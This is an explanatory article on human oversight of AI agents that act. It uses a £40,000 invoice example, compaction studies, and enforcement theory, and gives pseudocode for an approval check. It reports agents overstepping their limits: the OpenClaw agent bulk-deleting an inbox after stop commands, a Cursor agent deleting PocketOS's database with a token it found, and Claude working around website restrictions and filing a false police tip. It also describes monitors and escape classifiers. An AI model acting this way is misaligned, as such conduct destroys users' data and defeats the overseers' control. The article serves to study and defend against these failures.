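# Human oversight of AI: what governments, companies and regulators can and cannot enforce when a system acts

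## What is human oversight of AI, and where does an action take effect?

Human oversight of AI means the arrangements that let a person understand, supervise, override or stop an AI system. A radiologist who corrects an error in an AI-written report exercises it, and so does a manager who can block a payment that software has prepared. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe it as a deliberate activity that someone has to assign, train for and organise. They judge its effectiveness by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe.

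Oversight has become harder since AI models began to act. An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, so it can change a database or pay a bill as well as produce text. Governments, companies and regulators all say that a human must be in charge of such systems, but they have very different powers. Which of them can stop an agent before it takes a particular action?

### The path of a payment

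Suppose a company uses an agent to handle supplier bills, and an employee asks it to pay an invoice for £40,000. Company policy requires the finance director's approval for any payment above £10,000.

The request first enters the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next output. Besides the employee's message, the context holds the company's standing instructions, the contents of the invoice and descriptions of the available tools. OpenAI's *Function calling* explains that the software adds these descriptions to the model's instructions. If the £10,000 rule appears only in the context, it is an instruction-level rule, which works only if the model retains and follows it. The company can impose a firmer limit at this stage by leaving the payment tool off the list of available tools.

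The model then outputs a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies the details, here the supplier's account number, the amount and a reference. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says that "the model never runs anything on its own." Other code receives the request and carries it out, and no money moves until it does. That code can check that the call has the right form, but Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, point out that a valid call can still be wrong in substance. For example, it could contain a fraudster's account number that has as many digits as the supplier's.

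The call goes to the harness, the software around the model, which can run, refuse or hold it. The company can install a pre-execution check here, outside the model, that must pass before the action can run. It can also use a permission prompt, which asks a person to approve or refuse one proposed action. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a harness that pauses and shows the user the tool's name, the proposed details and the reason for the call. The user can approve, refuse or change it. After a refusal, the model receives a message saying so and continues, possibly with another attempt.

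Under a rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the harness escalates a call to a person if the estimated chance of success falls below a threshold, the action is on a list of irreversible ones, or the cost exceeds a limit on what the agent may spend alone. If that limit is £10,000, the invoice goes to the finance director however high the estimated chance of success. Four payments of £10,000 each would pass the cost test because none exceeds the limit. To catch them, the company would have to list bank transfers as irreversible or have the harness add up related payments.

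Some tool calls never reach the company's harness. Anthropic runs certain tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, where one request can trigger several operations before the company receives a response. A payment tool would normally run in the company's own code, but only Anthropic can check individual calls to the tools on its servers.

To reach the bank, the harness presents a credential, such as a digital token that proves authority to use the account. If the credential only allows the agent to read balances, or caps transfers at £5,000, the £40,000 transfer fails without anyone having to notice a problem. It is less clear what a valid credential proves. Strong customer authentication, the regime that UK payment firms follow to verify a payer, largely assumes a human who can produce, say, a password and a fingerprint. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the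 rewiring of payment regulation* describes possible ways to fit agents into this regime, including a token that a customer authenticates once and the agent then uses for later payments. Such a token shows that somebody authorised the agent at some time, but not that anybody looked at this invoice.

The bank's system now accepts or refuses the transfer. It can refuse for the bank's own reasons, such as insufficient funds or suspected fraud. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, has asked firms to consider whether they should accept payments instructed by an AI agent at all, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. After the bank's system responds, the harness logs the call, the approval and the result, which is too late to stop the transfer, but the log is important later.

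The bank's acceptance is the point of execution, the last moment before a requested action takes effect in an outside system. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang, Wang and Deng, 2026) uses the term "execution boundary" for the last point at which something can still deny the action. Wu and colleagues work at a security company and propose a scheme for controlling that point, but they start from a real problem, which is that an approval may cover an earlier version of the action than the one that finally arrives. The finance director approves the invoice on Monday. On Tuesday the agent reads an email with new bank details for the supplier, then requests payment to an account the director never saw.

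*Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), a paper on agents that work with shared data, calls the boundary between a model's decision and its effect "the only place enforcement is possible". This seems right for a single payment. A company may set a spending limit months ahead, but the limit blocks nothing until the model attempts a payment that exceeds it. But Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a company's setup determines whether every route to an effect passes through the check. If the company attached the check only to the payment tool, an agent with a web browser and a saved banking login could bypass it by making the same transfer on the bank's website.

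### In the loop and on the loop

A person is in the loop when the system cannot act until that person decides, and on the loop when the system acts while the person watches and may intervene. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare a person in the loop to a gate and a person on the loop to a switch. Suppose a finance director who oversees a company's payments is away. If payments need the director's approval, suppliers go unpaid. If payments go out at five o'clock unless the director cancels them, they all go out, including any mistaken ones.

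An influential scale of automation places these two arrangements at adjacent levels. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it allows the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux argue that this treats a change in kind as one more increment. They also extend "on the loop" to people who are not present when the system acts, such as an auditor who reads the logs every week or a manager who sets limits in advance and revises them with experience. The manager's limit can stop the £40,000 payment without the manager ever learning of it, but the auditor can do nothing about the payment.

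UK financial firms still mostly keep people in the loop. In a survey published by the Bank of England and the FCA in October 2026, 80% of firms had deployed AI agents but only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Fewer than 10% expected agents to take high-impact steps such as initiating payments, even counting planned deployments. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the detailed findings rest on 105 full responses and describe the participating firms, not the whole sector. In September 2026 the payments company GoCardless collected the UK's first live agent-led payment between bank accounts, a donation to the food bank charity Trussell. The agent handled the conversation and the donor confirmed the payment, according to GoCardless' *Five lessons from testing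 agentic payments with the FCA* (2026).

This may not last. In *The Mills Review*, a study of AI in retail finance for the FCA, Mills (2026) expects people to move from operating AI as a tool towards approving the actions it prepares and, in some uses, only watching it act within agreed limits. Seers (2026) reported for Reuters that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, considers it unrealistic to rely on a human in the loop for every action an agent takes.

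Nor does a person in the loop necessarily oversee anything. Someone who must click "approve" before each payment is a gate in the mechanical sense, since the payment cannot leave without the click. If that person clicks every time without looking, the click is one more step in an automatic process. Two cases in the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, show how this comes about:

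- In Poland, between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers had the authority to override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.
- In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were formally responsible for reviewing automated debt notices to welfare recipients. Many passed the notices on without proper review, under targets that put volume ahead of accuracy.

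The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research. The person needs a means to intervene, the information to judge the case, the freedom to overrule the system, and intentions that suit the role. A finance director whose screen shows only "Pay supplier, £40,000?" can intervene but lacks the information to judge the payment, because the screen does not show the changed account number. Approval fatigue, the decline in attention as a person answers many permission prompts, can weaken oversight even when the screen shows everything.

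Baum and Laux define oversight as an on-the-loop role, because an overseer stands outside the process while an approver is part of it. This is partly a choice of words. An approver who reads the invoice, calls the supplier and refuses the payment has reduced the risk by any ordinary measure, and Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both roles, though that person loses some critical distance. More usefully, they argue that giving someone a place in the process does not give them the capacity to use it. The EU's AI Act is based on the same assumption when it requires effective oversight of high-risk systems.

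### Preventing, detecting and punishing

Prevention stops a wrong payment before the bank accepts it. Detection reveals the payment after it has gone, as when an accountant reconciles the books the next morning and finds an unfamiliar account number. Punishment imposes a penalty on a person or company afterwards, such as a dismissal or a fine. An article on the legal site Mondaq objects to calling advance approval, monitoring and later correction all "human review", because the shared name obscures which risk each can reduce.

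Oversight can prevent a loss only before the action takes effect, regardless of how much time has passed. A reviewer can still prevent a loss by examining payments that the bank has held overnight. If a monitor raises an alarm one second after the bank has sent the money, it has only detected the loss, and the company then has to ask for the money back. The company cannot undo the leak of a customer file, because no one can make the recipients forget its contents.

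Detection and punishment affect later payments. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which people study many cases together and then retrain or redesign the system. The prospect of a fine similarly gives a company a reason to build a better check. It can influence people and firms, but it cannot stop a tool call already under way.

### Three things called a control

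The Mondaq article separates three things a company may mean when it says it has a control over payments: the stated rule, the mechanism that carries it out, and the evidence that the mechanism worked. In the example, the rule is the sentence in company policy about the finance director's approval. The mechanism might be a harness that holds every call above £10,000 until the director answers, together with a credential that the bank will not accept for larger sums without a second authorisation. The evidence is the record of what the director saw and decided, and which payment the bank then made. Auditors have long drawn a similar distinction between a control's design, its implementation and how effectively it operates.

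An oversight policy, a working check and records can each exist without the others. A company may have the policy but a workflow that approves payments automatically. It may have a working check but no records, so it cannot tell whether the check failed in the cases that mattered. Records can also mislead. A log entry that reads "approved" shows that someone's credentials reached the approval screen, but not whether that person saw the invoice or had time to read it.

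Zhu and Cai call an agent's success verifiable only if evidence outside the model's own account can confirm it. An agent's statement that the finance director approved a payment is still model output, so the company needs a record from the approval system or the bank to confirm the approval.

### Three kinds of authority

A government can make rules that bind everyone in its territory, create and empower regulators, and enforce its rules through the courts. It can also make declarations, or set contract terms when it buys AI systems. These powers apply in general terms, and mostly before a system acts. No minister sees the £40,000 tool call, so a government's effect on it depends on what the companies along the path have built. But a government that runs its own agents, in a benefits office for example, controls a harness and credentials as any company would.

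Different companies control different technical means of stopping the payment. The developer trains the model and can make it more likely to refuse or to ask first. The company that uses the agent configures the harness, issues the credential and employs the finance director. The bank makes the final decision, usually without knowing what the employee asked for. If one of them fails, a later check by another may still catch the failure, but only if that check covers what went wrong.

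Legislation gives a regulator powers over particular firms, products or activities. Depending on its mandate, it may license a firm, demand documents, inspect systems, order changes or impose fines. It can require a firm to install a check between a request and its effect, and the firm then has to make the check work. For example, The Paypers reports that the FCA holds a regulated firm and its senior managers responsible for compliance even when another company supplied the AI. The FCA also says it will use its powers against companies that offer regulated services without authorisation. Such action can shut down a payment service, but it does not recover the £40,000 if the bank has already sent it.

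## What happens when the approval rule is only an instruction to the model?

A company can add its £10,000 approval rule to an agent's instructions in a minute. An instruction such as "ask the finance director first" makes the model more likely to ask the director and less likely to make a payment call. But if the model makes the call without approval, the harness will still run it unless the harness separately checks calls against the rule.

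An instruction can strongly influence what a model does. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested agents built on seven models on nine tasks in which the natural response to a request would break a rule, such as a ban on purchases above $100. The agents took the forbidden action in 47% of runs when the rule was absent from their context, but never when it was fully visible there. After a week's trial of such an agent, a company could reasonably conclude that the rule worked.

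Agents are more likely to break an approval rule under pressure. *Concordat* (2026) tested customer-service agents that had to get a customer's explicit yes before making a change, such as downgrading a family's flights. The agents always complied when customers were cooperative. Under pressure, an agent using a Claude Haiku model broke the rule in 29 of 128 runs, and one using GPT-4.1 broke it in 13 of 50. There were no violations when software withheld the tools for making changes until the customer said yes. A test that scores only the final booking would miss violations of the rule, because the booking looks the same whether or not the customer agreed to it.

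An agent may also break the rule to finish its task. Developers prompt and train agents to keep working until they finish, because this improves results on long jobs. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) used three tasks that an agent could complete only by breaking a documented rule. Three open-weights models broke the rule in 38.9% of runs, and in 68.8% once the researchers added a harness that encouraged persistence. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests a similar conflict, in which an agent understands a constraint but can do better on a performance target by ignoring it.

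Sometimes the model misreads the situation. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission of a web form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

### How a rule drops out of the context

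A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session nears that limit, the harness usually has the model summarise the work so far, then replaces the history with the summary. Developers call this compaction. If the summary omits the approval rule, the model carries on without it, and no error message appears.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 real coding sessions in which earlier conversation had been compacted into a summary. They used language models to extract 269 instructions that users had given before compaction and to judge which survived in the next summary. The summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 37% of those about what not to do or touch. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, which doesn't include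 the prohibitions. An agent can also recover a lost feature request by reading the half-built program, but an instruction such as "don't touch the database" may appear only in the conversation.

Telling the model to preserve the rules did not solve this. In another of their experiments, agents had to rebuild a piece of software under three rules against cheating, and the prompt for each summary asked for constraints that should persist. On average, the first summary still lost about one of the three rules, and the tenth about two. Claude Opus 4.6 lost an average of 0.51 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex lost 2.73. However, the agents that cheated had started cheating before the first summary, so the lost rules cannot explain why they began.

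Chen's experiment shows more directly how the loss affects behaviour. After a single compaction, the violation rate across the seven models rose from zero to 30%. For the $100 spending limit, which resembles the finance director's rule, it rose by 43 percentage points. Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, which raises the rate. Results ranged from no violations for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. The rate also depended heavily on which model wrote the summary. In a test on company-specific rules, GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summary and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's.

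A company can reduce the risk by putting the rule in the system message, a block of standing instructions that many harnesses preserve when they summarise everything else. In Chen's tests, compaction caused no additional violations when the rule was in the system message, but a rise of 50 points when it was a user instruction. Violations also fell to zero when the harness put the rule back after every compaction. Both measures keep the rule in the model's context, but they still depend on the model following it.

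### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Her message, which Willison (2026) reproduces, added "don't action until I tell you to". The same workflow had worked for weeks on a test inbox, according to Fortune (2026). Yue said that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the agent lost the instruction.

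The agent began deleting emails in bulk. Yue asked from her phone at 6:00 pm what it was doing. She typed "Do not do that" at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02 and typed "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the commands kept running. She had to run to the Mac mini hosting the agent to stop it. Fortune reported that she lost the entire inbox. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

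Yue's rule existed only as a sentence in the conversation. The agent needed only to read the mail to make suggestions, but it also had permission to run commands that deleted mail. A read-only credential would have blocked every deletion. A harness that held each delete command until Yue approved it would also have blocked them, even after the model had lost her instruction.

Yue's stop messages had the same weakness as the original rule, because a typed "stop" works only if the harness passes it to the model in time and the model then complies. Shutting down the agent's process does not depend on the model's compliance, but Yue could not do that from her phone.

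Yue attributed the loss to compaction, but the website CoClaw notes that the public record does not independently confirm this. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue also said that she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files but might have missed something.

Her explanation is plausible, though. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) recreated the situation with a different model, gpt-oss-120b, and the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, the agent deleted no emails before compaction. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction. When the researchers restated the rule in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. A user who notices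 that an agent has lost a rule therefore cannot rely on typing it again.

### PocketOS's database

PocketOS sells software that car rental businesses use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, an agent in Cursor, an AI code editor, deleted the live production database that PocketOS's customers depended on. Crane, the company's founder, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, blaming both Cursor and Railway, which hosted the data.

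By Crane's account, the agent was using Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task in a staging environment, a separate area for testing changes. It tried to fix a credential mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway. It looked for an access token to do this and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also gave full authority over the company's Railway account, including the power to delete volumes. A single call deleted the database in nine seconds, along with the volume's backups, which Railway stored on the same volume.

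Crane says that two sets of written rules, Cursor's system prompt and PocketOS's own project rules, should have prevented this. When he asked the agent for an explanation, it quoted a rule against "destructive/irreversible git commands" without a user's request and wrote that it had broken every principle it had been given. Crane calls this a confession. It is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can produce a plausible explanation from the transcript afterwards, but it does suggest that the rules were still in the context.

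The wording of the quoted rule may have mattered. It banned destructive git commands, but git is a tool for managing versions of code, and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command. Most people would understand that the ban also covered deleting the production database. When the rule is only an instruction, the company relies on the model to make that inference before it acts. Crane concludes that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing."

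Railway's server accepted the call because the token was valid, and it required no confirmation. The deletion would have failed if the token had been limited to domain changes. A confirmation step that the agent could not complete by itself would have given someone at PocketOS the chance to refuse.

*AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) includes a reply from Railway spokesperson Sarah Bedell, who said that a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token had called an old endpoint (an address that accepts requests from software). That endpoint lacked the delayed deletion that Railway's dashboard and command-line tool already had, and Railway has since added it. The article includes no reply from Cursor. Crane says Railway never warned PocketOS how much authority the token carried. Many users on X thought PocketOS was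 also at fault, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

PocketOS worked from a three-month-old backup for two days until Railway recovered the deleted data, Computing reports. Tom's Hardware (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete, and Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that both Crane and Railway confirmed that the data had been restored. Before the recovery, customers arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent a day helping those businesses reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

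Chandler also describes a similar case from March 2026. An agent in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, deleted DataTalks.Club's production database while trying to remove duplicates the agent had created. Amazon's cloud service restored the data within a day. Alexey Grigorev, the founder of DataTalks.Club, then added precautions outside the agent: more backups, daily tests of restoring them and protection against deletion.

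### Training the model to stop and ask

A developer can also try to train the model to stop and ask without being instructed to. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to text, and compaction does not alter them. Chen's results suggest that this can help. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules such as the spending limit, but by only 6 points for general safety norms that models often follow without instructions. No model disclosed a customer's social security number after losing the rule against it.

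Training that rewards only the result can also teach a model to ignore rules. In *RLVP* (2026), agents trained this way learned to solve their tasks but broke procedural rules, such as a requirement to check a condition before acting, in nearly every run. When training also penalised violations, the violation rate fell almost to zero and the agents still solved most of the tasks. This works for rules that software can check during training. Developers cannot write a penalty for every situation an agent will meet, so they also need the model to apply what it has learned to new cases.

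*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes research at Anthropic that tested Claude mainly in fictional scenarios where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant turned down very similar opportunities lowered the rate only to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%. Expanding that dataset to 85 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) reduced it to about 1%.

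The researchers achieved the same improvement with only 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user asks for advice about a dilemma, such as whether to evade oversight to achieve a reasonable goal, and the assistant gives a thoughtful answer. The assistant faces no dilemma itself and uses no tools. This training also improved the model's behaviour on a broader automated audit, whereas training directly on scenarios similar to the test did not. In a separate experiment, training on stories about AIs behaving well and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

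Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found further evidence that explanations matter. They trained models on documents discussing the developer's specification for their behaviour, then on identical examples. The models could still acquire different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed.

These results are encouraging, but blackmail is very different from deleting the wrong storage volume. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to game its rewards if its training encouraged that. They also say that Anthropic has used the techniques on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which scored zero on the misalignment tests. Those models include Opus 4.6, which deleted PocketOS's database without asking.

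*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial summary of an Anthropic system card, reports that in Claude Code, Opus 4.6 took destructive actions in 40–48% of tests and the newer Claude Mythos Preview in 18–25%. The testers had supplied part of the model's output in advance, so these rates do not show how often this happens in normal use. The results suggest that newer models have improved but still sometimes take destructive actions.

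Good behaviour in one setting may also fail to carry over to another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on scenarios similar to the tests, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. Companies that deploy an agent have little way of knowing in advance whether its training will be effective in their setting.

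### Claude on real websites

In October 2026 Anthropic published a report on unintended actions by Claude models on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Search Engine Journal reports that the company attributed most of them to persistence, meaning that when Claude could not finish a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. For example, a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form submitted the real form after it lost access to the copy. In other cases Claude obtained data that visitors normally had to pay for. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

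Anthropic has more control over Claude's training than anyone else, yet it did not respond with training alone. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that the company moved some evaluations offline, restricted the models' web tools and built software to detect and block such actions. In Anthropic's tests, the new blocks stopped every case in the report, according to *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Anthropic is also reviewing its training environments so that they do not reward workarounds. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a separate classifier for attempts to escape a test environment. The classifier blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

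One of the October cases shows why training is still worth pursuing. Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it came across a police page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. It submitted a tip falsely claiming to remember someone who matched a description, and the police system marked the tip as spam. The model's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but not submitting forms, and their author had probably not imagined that the model would make a false witness statement.

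A block on all form submissions would have prevented the tip, but also every legitimate task that involved a form. A model with a reliable aversion to deceiving people could have filled in harmless forms and left this one alone, without anyone having to foresee the case. Haiku 4.5 did not show that restraint, so the example is better evidence that such training is worth pursuing than that it already works.

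Training is much less suited to rules that vary between companies. Anthropic does not know that a particular company requires its finance director to approve payments above £10,000. The company has to supply that rule, either as text in the model's context or as a limit in the software that handles the payment.

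## Which rules can software enforce before an action runs?

Payment software can block every payment above £10,000 that lacks the finance director's approval, even if an AI agent has lost, misread or ignored the rule. But some of the rules a company most wants to enforce cannot be written as software checks, and others stop working if someone switches them off.

A check that runs before an action has to receive every action of the kind it governs, run where the agent cannot alter it, and allow or block the action before it takes effect. Security engineers call such a component a reference monitor. *VIGIL* (2026), a paper on enforcing rules for agents, defines it as a "trusted, unbypassable component" that examines security-relevant events and aborts any that violate a policy.

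*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder, set out eight principles for computers that many people share. One of them, complete mediation, is that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." It covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. A payment that an agent retries after a crash therefore needs the same check as any other payment.

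Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the person's authority may have changed since then. The US cybersecurity agencies CISA and NSA and their allied counterparts now give similar advice about AI agents. They recommend evaluating the policy at each call, not once when the agent starts, according to *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026).

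Another of the 1975 principles is to list what is permitted and refuse everything else. If a supplier is missing from a list of permitted payees, the payment fails and somebody complains, whereas a fraudster missing from a list of forbidden payees gets paid and perhaps nobody notices. Joshi and colleagues built a prototype that extends this principle to failures of the check itself, so it also refuses an action when there is a timeout, an internal error or a missing rule. The drawback is that an outage in the checking software stops every payment the agent makes, including urgent ones.

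### Schneider's result

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Schneider worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it watches a system one step at a time and halts it when the next step would break the rule. Such a monitor has no information about what the system will do later or what it might have done instead.

Call the sequence of steps a system takes a run, and write A(σ) for "run σ is acceptable". Let σ[..i] be the first i steps of σ, and let τσ be the steps of τ followed by those of σ. The monitor's limits then impose three conditions on any rule it enforces:

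- The monitor judges each run by itself. A system therefore satisfies the rule exactly when A(σ) holds for every run σ that the system can produce.
- The monitor cannot let a bad beginning pass in the hope that later steps will put it right, because the system might stop before they happen. If a finite beginning τ is unacceptable, every run that continues from it must be unacceptable too: ¬A(τ) ⇒ ∀σ ¬A(τσ).
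- The monitor has to reject a bad run after a finite number of steps: ¬A(σ) ⇒ ∃i ¬A(σ[..i]).

Together these conditions give

¬A(σ) ⇒ ∃i ∀τ ¬A(σ[..i]τ)

Computer scientists call a rule a safety property if every violation shows at some finite step and nothing that happens afterwards can repair it. The term is narrower than safety in the everyday sense. Schneider proved that a monitor that can only halt a run cannot enforce rules other than safety properties.

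Software also cannot enforce some safety properties, because a monitor must be able to prevent a violation as well as recognise it. "No supplier waits more than 30 days for payment" is a safety property, because on the 31st day the violation is complete and permanent. But halting the agent does not prevent the violation, because the days keep passing. Schneider makes this point about a rule that nobody may be denied a resource for more than a set number of seconds.

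*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends the analysis to agents that send emails and move money. The paper describes a gate that can allow, block or replace a tool call before it takes effect, but must not change runs that comply with the rule. The gate can enforce exactly the safety properties its memory can represent, provided it gets correct answers about the facts the rule mentions. Examples include a daily cap on transfers to each recipient and a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws access.

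"Never email personal data to an unapproved recipient" is harder to enforce. Software can check the recipient against a list, but whether the message contains personal data is a judgement that a classifier will sometimes get wrong. Ray shows that the amount of information available to a gate limits how accurate it can be. At that limit, it can miss fewer violations only by blocking more legitimate emails.

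### Approval, review and attention

"No payment above £10,000 without a valid prior approval" is a safety property. If the seventh step of a run is an unapproved payment of £40,000, the run breaks the rule at that step. A director's approval the next day cannot undo the breach, because the rule requires approval beforehand. A monitor can enforce the rule by refusing that step.

"Every payment is eventually reviewed" is not a safety property, because no finite step can show that the rule has been broken. Somebody could still review the payment tomorrow, however long it has waited. Ray considers an almost identical rule, "every pay is eventually followed by a confirm". A gate that lets the payment through cannot reverse it if the confirmation never comes, but blocking the payment also blocks the runs in which the confirmation would have come.

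The company can replace this rule with one that software can enforce, though each substitute gives up something:

- The harness can hold each payment until a reviewer confirms it. This takes a more powerful mechanism than Schneider's, one that can delay an action and release it later. Every payment then has a review, but a supplier whose invoice nobody reviews is never paid.
- The harness can refuse new payments while any earlier one has gone unreviewed for more than a day. This is a safety property, and the harness can prevent the forbidden step. It stops the backlog from growing, but it cannot make anyone review the payments already sent.
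- The harness can record a duty to review the payment and raise an alarm if the deadline passes.

Joshi and colleagues' prototype takes the last approach. In one example, an agent may install software on a company machine only if it accepts a duty to notify the head of information security. The prototype adds the duty to the result the agent receives, registers a deadline, and escalates if the agent does not comply. Joshi and colleagues point out that Rego and Cedar, two languages in which companies write access rules, have no built-in way to express such a duty. But the notification still depends on the agent following an instruction, and the software outside the model guarantees only that it will escalate a missed deadline.

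"A competent, attentive human is in control" does not describe a sequence of events that software can test. The harness receives the same click on "approve" whether the director studied the invoice or was on the phone about something else.

Saltzer and Schroeder define a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before gaining access to something, and say that it introduces "an opportunity for human judgment". An approval gate can enforce that opportunity. A company can also enforce conditions such as a current training certificate for the approver, a screen that displays the full account number, or approval by two different people. These conditions make good judgement more likely, but an inattentive approver could satisfy all of them.

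In Ray's theory, adding a person to the gate does not remove this difficulty. Ray treats escalation to a human as equivalent to the other mechanisms only if that person never lets through an action that breaks the rule, and proves no separate result for people who make mistakes.

### The £40,000 payment in code

Suppose the finance director approves the £40,000 invoice at 3 pm on Monday, for payment to the supplier's account ending in 4417 by 5 pm on Tuesday. The approval system stores those details and signs the record with a key that the agent cannot read. Before each payment, the harness runs a check like this:

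```
before pay(payee_account, amount, approval_id):

    if amount <= 10,000 pounds: allow

    a = approval record with this approval_id
    refuse unless a exists and its signature is valid
    refuse unless a.approver is the finance director
    refuse unless a.payee_account == payee_account
    refuse unless a.amount == amount
    refuse unless current_time < a.expiry
    refuse unless a.status changes from UNUSED to USED
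                  in a single step
    allow

on any error or timeout: refuse
```

On Tuesday morning the agent requests a payment of £40,000 to the account ending in 4417. Every condition holds, so the harness marks the approval as used and sends the payment. If the agent has meanwhile read an email with new bank details and requests a payment to an account ending in 9082, the harness blocks it because the account numbers differ, however convincing the email was. If the bank's reply is lost and the agent tries to pay again, the harness blocks the second payment because the approval has already been used. An unused approval would have expired by Wednesday.

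The harness must check and update an approval's status in a single step, because two copies of the same request could arrive together. If it did these separately, it might accept both copies before marking the approval as used. Wu and colleagues tested this in a prototype for money transfers. In each of 100 trials, they sent 32 simultaneous requests with the same approval, and exactly one succeeded. Their scheme also lets someone revoke an approval before it is used.

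The harness marks the approval as used before it sends the payment. If the bank then rejects the transfer, the director has to approve it again, which is annoying. Marking the approval after the payment would be worse, because a crash between the two steps could lead to a second payment.

Payment law already contains such a rule, called dynamic linking. Where it applies, the FCA's *Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication* requires the payment firm to tell the payer the amount and the payee, and to generate an authentication code specific to both. *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*, the EU version of the rule, adds that the code the firm accepts must correspond to the original amount. The pseudocode applies the same principle inside the company by linking the director's approval to the agent's request.

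The check cannot detect a forged invoice. If one deceives the director on Monday, the agent will have a valid approval for a fraudulent payment on Tuesday. Wu and colleagues say their scheme also does not establish that the evidence behind an approval is true, or that the recorded request matches what the person wanted.

The rule allowing payments up to £10,000 is the weakest, because an agent can get around it by splitting the invoice into four payments. Even if the harness limited the total paid to each account in a day, much like Ray's daily cap, the agent could spread the payments over four days. The company could total payments over a month or for each invoice instead, but more routine payments would then go to the director.

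### Which rules belong in the check?

Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, proposes a test for deciding which of an organisation's rules to enforce while an agent is running. A rule is a strong candidate only if:

- software can observe the event before it happens;
- the rule is definite enough to give a clear answer;
- the organisation can tolerate the interruption;
- a review afterwards would come too late.

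Observability and definiteness determine whether software can enforce the rule, and the other two conditions whether enforcement is worthwhile. Software might easily detect a misspelling in an internal memo before it is sent, but someone can correct it later, so there is little reason to hold every memo for a check.

Koch applies the test to an agent that buys supplies for a company:

| Requirement | How suitable for enforcement while the agent runs | Main means |
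|---|---|---|
| Only approved vendors receive purchase orders | High | Check the vendor against a list before creating the order |
| Purchases above €5,000 need human approval | High | Hold the order until someone approves it |
| The agent can reach only the systems it needs | High to medium | Limited credentials, with further checks on particular actions |
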